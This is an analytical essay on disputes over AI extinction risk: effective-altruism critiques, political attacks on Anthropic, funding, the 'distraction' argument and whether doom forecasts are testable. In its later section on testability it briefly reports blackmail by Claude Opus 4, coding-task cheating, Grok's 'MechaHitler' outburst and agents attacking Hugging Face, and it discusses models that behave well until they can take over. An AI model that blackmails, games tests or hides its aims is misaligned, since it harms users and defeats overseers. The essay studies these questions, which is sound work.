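Longtermism does affect how much a risk matters. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, comparable to the toll of a large earthquake. If the lives of 800 billion future people count equally, the expected loss rises to 808,000. Zach Graves, who runs the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, worries that such reasoning leads people to put "a lot of weight on very unlikely existential risks". He is right about that danger, but at the 10% that Hinton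 gives as his lower figure, the expected loss is 800 million people already alive, which people can object to without a theory about the far future. The ideology charge therefore matters most if the risk is tiny, which depends on how AI works.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument unrelated to ancestry. They say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose, and that developers should build AI for specific tasks instead. Many safety advocates would agree with most of that.

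### The cult charge and the damage from FTX

Some critics put the charge more bluntly and call effective altruism a cult. Connell used the word in 2023, and Politico's other sources described young staff in Washington who shared group houses and believed they were saving the world. Torres (2026) goes further, calling the movement "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*.

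*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) makes the most detailed case about the neighboring rationalist community. Duncan, a software engineer, describes stories of salvation, abusive psychological experiments and an interest in race science, and thinks this history matters because people from that community now ask the public to trust them on AI. Prosecutors have also brought murder charges against people linked to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalists.

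A group can do a lot of good and still treat its members badly, so Adelstein's joke that a cult that saves 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult" isn't much of a defense against the charge. A better test is how the group handles disagreement. Cults usually demand obedience to a leader and cut off members who doubt. Yudkowsky has had a great deal of authority among rationalists, and some of their smaller groups did control members' lives. But effective altruists constantly attack each other in public, and as the Forum discussion quoted in the last section shows, some of the harshest criticism of their ties to AI companies appears on their own website. Torres and Hanson both left and became well-known critics. The word "cult" fits a few fringe groups much better than it fits the thousands of people who give a tenth of their income to charity.

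The collapse of FTX did more damage than the label. Bankman-Fried had taken up "earning to give", getting rich in order to donate, after a lunch with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven charges for stealing $10 billion from customers and investors, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that earning to give made it easy to think the ends justified the means.

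Fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange has no bearing on whether software can escape human control. But the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in 2022 that people who claimed to be good at foreseeing rare disasters had failed to foresee the one about to destroy their own funder. The failure is more forgivable because Bankman-Fried was hiding the fraud, and professional investors with more access to the accounts missed it too. Cowen's point still gives some reason to doubt advocates who ask for trust in their personal judgment, but it doesn't weaken arguments that a reader can check.

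The movement has not always learned from the scandal. Manifund, a fundraising body for effective altruists, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) cites the hire and criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. It also mentions the considerable uproar over her appointment, which would be unlikely in a cult.

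### The administration's campaign in September 2026

A week after Coxon resigned, and around the time of Trump's "hoax" posts, the Trump administration took up these charges. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The next day, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and a promise that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

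A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and describe it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Amodei and his sister Daniela as builders of the network, under the heading "The Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting any of them to Amodei.

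Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. Daniela told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her denial is narrow, and her husband ran the movement's largest foundation. Anthropic's early staff and funders also had close ties to the movement. The memo has this history roughly right, but the history is not evidence about whether a model will obey a shutdown command.

The effective altruism movement was easy to attack. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. The administration also had its own reasons to attack Anthropic. After the company tried to restrict how the armed forces used its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused it of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military.

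Some of the hostility came from outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) had accused think tanks with the same funding of pushing Washington into an arms race with Beijing, whereas Sacks says the network would handicap America against China. Both could be partly right, since someone can want chip controls on China and safety rules at home. But a single foundation's grantees probably don't share one agenda if critics accuse them of such opposite aims.

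If the campaign was meant to calm the public, it did not obviously succeed. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Who spread the attacks

In his analysis of more than 10,000 posts, mentioned earlier, Tyler Johnston asked whether money motivates the critics. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, picked out dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks, and counted how often each of the nine lines of attack he identified appeared each day. All nine existed before September 2026, and all rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

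Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, a second industry-linked group called Innovation Council Action, or Sacks's podcast. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets". He grants that AI safety groups are well funded too and deserve skepticism.

Johnston's evidence for overlapping interests is better than his evidence for coordination. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden jump, but so would many people with the same opinions reacting to the same news. Leaked instructions, payments or identical wording would be more convincing than timing. He also collected only the critics' posts. Advocates posted heavily that month too, and the same search on their side would very likely have found many closely connected people with shared funders.

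Johnston is not a neutral observer either, since his Midas Project was among the seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. If a motive were enough to dismiss an analysis, readers would have to ignore Johnston, Sacks the investor, Goertzel the AI developer and Andreessen the $25 million donor, along with almost everyone else who knows much about AI.

### Disclosure and independence

The suspicion about money does support the modest demand that people who try to influence AI policy reveal who pays them, and advocates could do this better. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left magazine that later praised a book arguing that AI could destroy the human race. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the grant was for journalism about economic growth. That makes it weak evidence that anyone bought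 the review, but readers should have been able to judge that for themselves.

Coefficient Giving also supports organizations that both sides treat as impartial. Epoch AI, whose estimate of China's lag appears earlier, is due to receive $68 million over three years. Epoch's estimate of a short lag helps opponents of an American pause, which suggests that Epoch doesn't shape its results to please its funder. The foundation's staff also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

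The industry's political groups disclose much less. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's election spending tracker. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of the network's super PACs had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. Voters could see that the groups had spent the money, but not who finally received it.

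Disclosure also helps listeners decide how much weight to give agreement among experts. In the earlier example, a listener who put the chance of serious danger at 10% raised it to 31% after one well-informed warning. A second, independent warning of the same strength would raise it to 64%. If the second researcher learned her opinion from the first, the estimate should stay at 31%. People who share a funder, a reading list and sometimes a home have only partly independent opinions, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts, and the same is true of ten venture capitalists who agree that there is nothing to fear.

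Access to funding is harder to even out. Humanity AI, a group of foundations concerned with AI's effects on schools, workers and communities, announced a little over $18 million in new grants in 2026, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution was almost nine times that total. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it. A small number of people with similar views can therefore decide which research gets done.

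Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created a more serious conflict of interest than the one Sacks describes. Its employees are now very rich, and Pirate Wires expects many of them to give through a few funders close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. If AI safety groups come to depend on Anthropic shares for funding, a rule that hurt Anthropic would also shrink their budgets, giving them a reason to go easy on the company they most need to watch. Donors could reduce that conflict by selling their shares before they give and letting people with no stake in the company choose who gets the money.

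## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The wealth of AI safety's donors also bothers some critics who don't accuse anyone of taking money for an opinion. They argue that AI is already hurting people, and that time and money spent on extinction risk don't help those people. This distraction argument doesn't require doubting that advocates are sincere, and researchers can test much of it using records of news stories, grants and laws.

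### The harms critics have in mind

Soon after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, four AI researchers objected that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). They accused companies of exploiting workers and taking people's data to build products that enriched a few firms. They also said that synthetic media reproduced oppression and endangered the supply of reliable information. They wanted a say for the people affected, including immigrants who face "digital border walls" and workers traumatized by filtering the outputs of AI models.

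In an interview for *The big leap in artificial intelligence will come* (2024), Melanie Mitchell named disinformation, deepfakes and biased algorithms, such as those in facial recognition, as dangers of AI. She objected to putting "all the focus" on existential threats, which is milder than objecting to any focus on them. When the journalist asked whether society was adequately addressing current threats, she said yes, with a reservation about how hard regulation is, so she can't have thought the distraction had done much damage by then.

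*Nature* published a well-known version of the argument in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors complained that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told them that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

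Coxon's resignation revived the argument in September 2026. Marcus wrote that the constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse, and Ball (2026) titled his piece *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Gebru and colleagues had similarly warned that describing AI as a powerful mind lures people into trusting what it produces.

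On this view, the warnings help to cause present harms as well as drawing attention away from them. Research gives some support to the psychology behind this claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people treat AI systems like friends or trusted experts, and concludes that the way people describe these systems affects how others understand them. But a chatbot's fluent, friendly answers probably build more trust than an article about extinction does, and reading that AI might kill everyone could well make a doctor trust it less.

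### The argument in formal terms

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument so that they could check each step:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
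   - Political leaders write laws about possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

They reject most of it. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter that Gebru and colleagues criticized. His affiliation is a reason to check their arguments, which are better on some of the effects than on others.

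Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do, because it caused both the investment and the alarm. This fits the evidence that such warnings make poor advertising.

They are less convincing about executives. They note that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. But Kak complained that other communities are left out, and having many professors sign doesn't include the workers who filter violent text.

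Their evidence about companies is weak. They cite Google's chief executive, who called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the tool offline. Companies respond to embarrassing news, but that is little evidence of what their lobbyists discuss with legislators.

In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses along with more extreme dangers. These are good examples of policymakers addressing present harms amid talk of extinction, though none is more recent than 2024.

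The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so that more attention to one topic means less for another. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it gives two of them to extinction, eight are left for present harms. But if alarm about extinction leads it to hold 14 hearings, with two on extinction, 12 are about present harms. To show a distraction, critics therefore need evidence both that extinction takes a share of the attention and that the total didn't grow enough to make up for it.

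Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a reason to expect talk of extinction to draw attention away from present harms. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is the most direct route to distraction, but it isn't among the four effects, so a critic could give up all four and still claim that such talk distracts. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, which may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

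### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They were run in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

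The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
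| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, as intended. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger June study found a small rise instead, though with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is still possible. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

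The researchers' own opinions probably didn't produce this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes describing the alternative to present threats as "sci-fi doom", a phrase an AI safety advocate would be unlikely to use.

But the participants read five short items once and answered questions straight afterwards, while the public has heard such warnings for years. The experiment also gave people something extra to read, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased software, which readers then don't see. Hoes was suitably careful in telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

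### News coverage, research and grants

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count toward more than one category. About half covered social and economic risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third covered legal risks and rights. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of the articles, and existential risk appeared in 7%. Even if each article on existential risk had replaced one about another harm, coverage of other harms would have fallen by only about 7%.

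The model put about 15% of the 1,060 items checked into a plainly wrong category. The sample contains only free English-language articles, and an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction was covered heavily. The case for neglect is strongest for environmental harm, which received less than 2% of the articles. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team also found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental harms.

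Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on public interest and funding from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety camp. He found that after extinction became big news that spring, Google searches for most of the people and groups working on present harms held steady or rose, and several of the best-known critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. He also estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics, and most of the effects were too small to tell from zero. For these estimates, he assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of interest, which he admits is unrealistic.

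The grants he collected are firmer evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Gebru's institute also received a larger yearly grant that month. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

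Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is now much larger than the new grants from the Humanity AI foundations, though those grants are only part of what donors spend on present harms. The difference doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so its AI grants, if they displaced anything, probably displaced grants in those areas. The money may still draw people away from work on present harms, because a graduate student who could study either bias or loss of control may choose the field with more jobs.

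There is about as much research on AI safety as on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two, together about 6% of the total. "Safety" here includes practical work on making systems reliable, so the number of papers about extinction is much smaller. If safety research did pull people away from other work, far more people were working on the topics in the other 94% of papers than on AI ethics.

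### Laws on present harms and on catastrophe

The most serious version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. An essay in Scientific American argued that the AI companies' research reports misdirect regulators toward "imaginary scenarios". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a similar warning from the British House of Lords, which thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords added that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

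Among the main American measures, laws on catastrophic risk have not crowded out laws on present harms. We would expect them to have done so if talk of extinction had distracted legislators.

| Measure | Main concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Both | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring | Became law, but legislators postponed its start |
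| California's deepfake bills (2024) | Faked images, audio and video | Newsom signed them |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Newsom vetoed it |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Federal law |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | State law |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | State law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophe | State law from January 2027 |
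| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Catastrophe | Introduced in Congress |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, within weeks of SB 243, which protects teenagers who confide in chatbots, so concern about catastrophe didn't stop California from acting on a present harm. In Congress, the Take It Down Act passed while bills on catastrophic risk did not. These examples leave out many state bills and can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Discussion of catastrophe has also become more prominent since 2025, so the pattern may change.

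If warnings of catastrophe had been holding back action on present harms, such action should have become easier once a government stopped listening to them. The Trump administration dismissed the warnings in early 2025, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers at that year's Paris summit also moved away from existential risk. Yet in its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told the federal standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. This is only a rough test, because the administration disliked rules on both present harms and catastrophic risks. But it suggests that hostility to regulation held back work on present harms much more than fear of extinction did.

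### The visibility gap

A better version of the charge is that powerful institutions choose to pay attention to some harms and neglect others. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the risks of large AI models and sorted what they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They contrast this evidence with two international efforts of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say prioritized speculative catastrophes. They describe a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks.

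Experiments on newspaper readers can't refute the claim that talk of extinction distracts officials from present harms, because the officials who plan a summit could worry more about extinction than about bias even if every voter did the opposite. At the UK summit, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. This imbalance is likely to last because the people most exposed to present harms also have the least influence over such agendas.

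The organizers said they made this choice because existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison works for a biased hiring program, which a national court can deal with, but less well for labor conditions. American companies have paid workers in Kenya to label violent and sexual text so that chatbots learn to avoid it, and neither country can easily fix those workers' conditions by itself.

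The evidence for the gap is uneven. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed the research on harms carefully but didn't measure governments' agendas in the same way. Under the G7 code of conduct, companies are asked to look for harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, so the code fits their description less well than the summit does. The Paris summit changed direction only 15 months later.

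The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of what critics feared, because a body with expert staff and access to unreleased models was directed away from one of their main concerns. The institute does work on some present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so its remit favors security over fairness more than it favors future harms over present ones.

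### Measures that serve both concerns

Advocates often reply that the same rules can reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some critics of the focus on extinction also see an overlap. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) calls for institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones, and the Noema essay says that attention to present concerns can also counter long-term dangers.

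Rules about companies' conduct can address both present harms and the risk of extinction. If a company must report serious incidents, admit outside auditors and protect employees who speak up, the public is more likely to learn when a model discriminates or escapes its test environment. Gebru and colleagues agreed with parts of the pause letter they criticized, such as its call for watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media.

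It is less true of rules about particular models. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants may use a millionth of the computation that would bring a model under SB 53, so a law with that threshold does nothing for those applicants. Making hiring programs perfectly fair would not protect anyone from a pathogen designed with AI, either. Advocates who say a frontier safety law also takes care of present harms are usually exaggerating.

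Some measures that help one cause hurt the other. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, so that outsiders can look for bias and stolen work. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the publication of more efficient AI methods. That ban could cover a detailed account of how a company built its best model, and no compromise would fully satisfy both sides.

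### How the two camps get along

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the camps. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had a record that mixed safety and ethics. The method counts keywords, though, so a safety researcher who mentions fairness once can end up in the mixed group.

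Ethics researchers say that a focus on speculative dangers postpones justice for people AI is hurting now. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The quarrel is also personal, as Gebru's attack on the ideology of AI safety shows. She and her co-authors noted with disgust that a footnote in the pause letter listed eugenics among technologies with only "potentially catastrophic" effects.

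AI safety advocates and people focused on present harms have still taken the same side when politicians tried to stop regulation altogether. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have threatened rules on deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. Civil rights groups, child safety campaigners and AI safety advocates all opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Some writers on the left now combine the two concerns. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why private companies have so much power over the outcome.

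Grunewald came to regret the debate about distraction. He thinks the two camps mainly disagree about how large the risks are, and that they should argue about that instead. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, a single hearing on it is a waste, even if no other topic loses time. If it is one in ten, a legislature should make room for it, even if that leaves somewhat less time for its work on deepfakes. People who call something a distraction assume that it matters less than what it displaces. Critics like Mitchell assume this because they consider extinction very unlikely.

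## Whether the predictions are untestable or have already failed

One way to judge whether extinction is as unlikely as Mitchell thinks is to check the advocates' record, since people who have been right about AI so far deserve more trust about what comes next. Critics doubt that the record is good. Some say the predictions can't be tested, and others say that events have already refuted them. A single prediction can't be both untestable and refuted, but advocates have made many predictions, and each criticism fits some of them.

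### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the predictions are untestable. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they report, critics expect to destroy the world. They focus on Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they think it comes closest to a standard statement of the safety advocates' case. The book argues that AI trained by today's methods will have preferences very unlike ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

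Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the weaker AI systems that already exist. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without evidence of a plot.

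The comparison is a bit unfair, because we have good evidence that coworkers rarely poison each other. How often a model misbehaves is better evidence than any single friendly act. Suppose a dangerous model would do something hostile in one conversation out of 100, and a safe model in one out of 1,000. One friendly conversation would barely distinguish them, but 1,000 friendly conversations in a row would almost rule out the dangerous model.

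That reasoning fails if a dangerous model would behave well until it could win. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter who signs as S.K. points out that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides expect today's chatbots to be friendly, and their friendliness is evidence for neither. This is a sound defense of the theory, but it also supports much of the charge that the theory is untestable, because years of good behavior could never count against it.

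Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some observations in their online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehavior, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, and Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. This is a good objection to the book but a weaker one to the general argument. As one participant wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

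Another participant there argued that some of the risks follow logically from what a very capable system could do, so demanding observations of them today is "silly". He added that when researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. His complaint about experiments is fair. But the logical argument depends on its premises, and the premise that training produces the wrong goals is a claim about how AI works, which observation can support or undermine.

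Barnett and colleagues have a testable theory of their own. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say this will stop working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody gets a second try. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will first pass through a long middle stage, in which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't wipe out humanity. If they are right, developers should notice serious problems during that stage and get them under control.

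### Which predictions survivors can score

Anyone who checks a prediction of human extinction will find that it hasn't come true, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, because nobody would be left to check if it had. Many of the best-known predictions are also conditional. Yudkowsky's applies only once somebody builds superintelligence, and nobody has, so his prediction has not failed.

When a forecaster gives a probability of extinction by a certain date, surviving past that date is evidence against the forecast, but only weak evidence if the probability was low. Suppose a listener finds two forecasters equally credible: Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and a skeptic, who puts it at 0.1%. If the listener treats Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and humanity survives the decade, his confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

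Shorter-term and more alarming forecasts are easier to test. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, problems with misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of side effects such as a major war. Survivors could check most of those outcomes. If a skeptic gave the forecast a 1% chance, one year without such a disruption would lower an undecided listener's confidence in Shlegeris over the skeptic from 50% to 45%. If both repeated their forecasts every year, five such years would lower it to 26%.

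People can learn more from predictions about the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. Some are about how fast AI will improve, such as when it will take over programming or AI research. Others are about how it will behave, such as whether it will cheat on tests, deceive the people overseeing it or go beyond the limits they set. These predictions can be tested without anyone dying, and many are old enough to check.

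### GPT-2 and the pause letter

Critics who say the predictions have failed often start with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts as possible misuses, but didn't mention extinction or a loss of control. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* traces the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage. Three of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote the OpenAI post, which is one reason critics still bring it up.

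OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, it published a version 8% of the full size in February and one about a quarter of the full size in May. Outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. When the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, so holding it back any longer would have achieved little.

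Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. But OpenAI found no sign of misuse in the first nine months, when most people could use only the smaller versions. GPT-2 therefore modestly supports critics who think AI companies exaggerate what their newest model can do. It isn't an example of a failed prediction of catastrophe, because nobody at OpenAI had predicted one.

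The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 is an even weaker example. It asked for a six-month halt and gave no date for a disaster. It presented the worst risks as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of civilization. Companies have since trained far more powerful models without a catastrophe, which counts somewhat against any signers who expected one by now. But the letter did make a testable claim that AI's own creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control" it.

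### The "AI 2027" dates

*AI 2027* gave critics much more to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025 and wanted it to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In one ending, governments and companies slow down; in the other, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

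The psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent skeptic, quotes that passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) and then notes that 2027, its authors' most likely year, is about six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and the passage puts the killings three years later.

A forecaster's most likely year can differ from their median, the date by which they see even odds. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think AGI will probably come later. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. The Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that The Guardian and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with newer medians, which made the forecast seem to have slipped further than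 it had. The Project deserves some of the blame, because it named the scenario after a year that most readers would take as the prediction and added a note about the longer medians only in November 2025.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts have moved a lot. The table gives the years by which they saw a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
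|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When Lifland gave his forecast of 2060 in 2021, he was deliberately discounting the views of AI safety people, whom he suspected of a bias toward early dates. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

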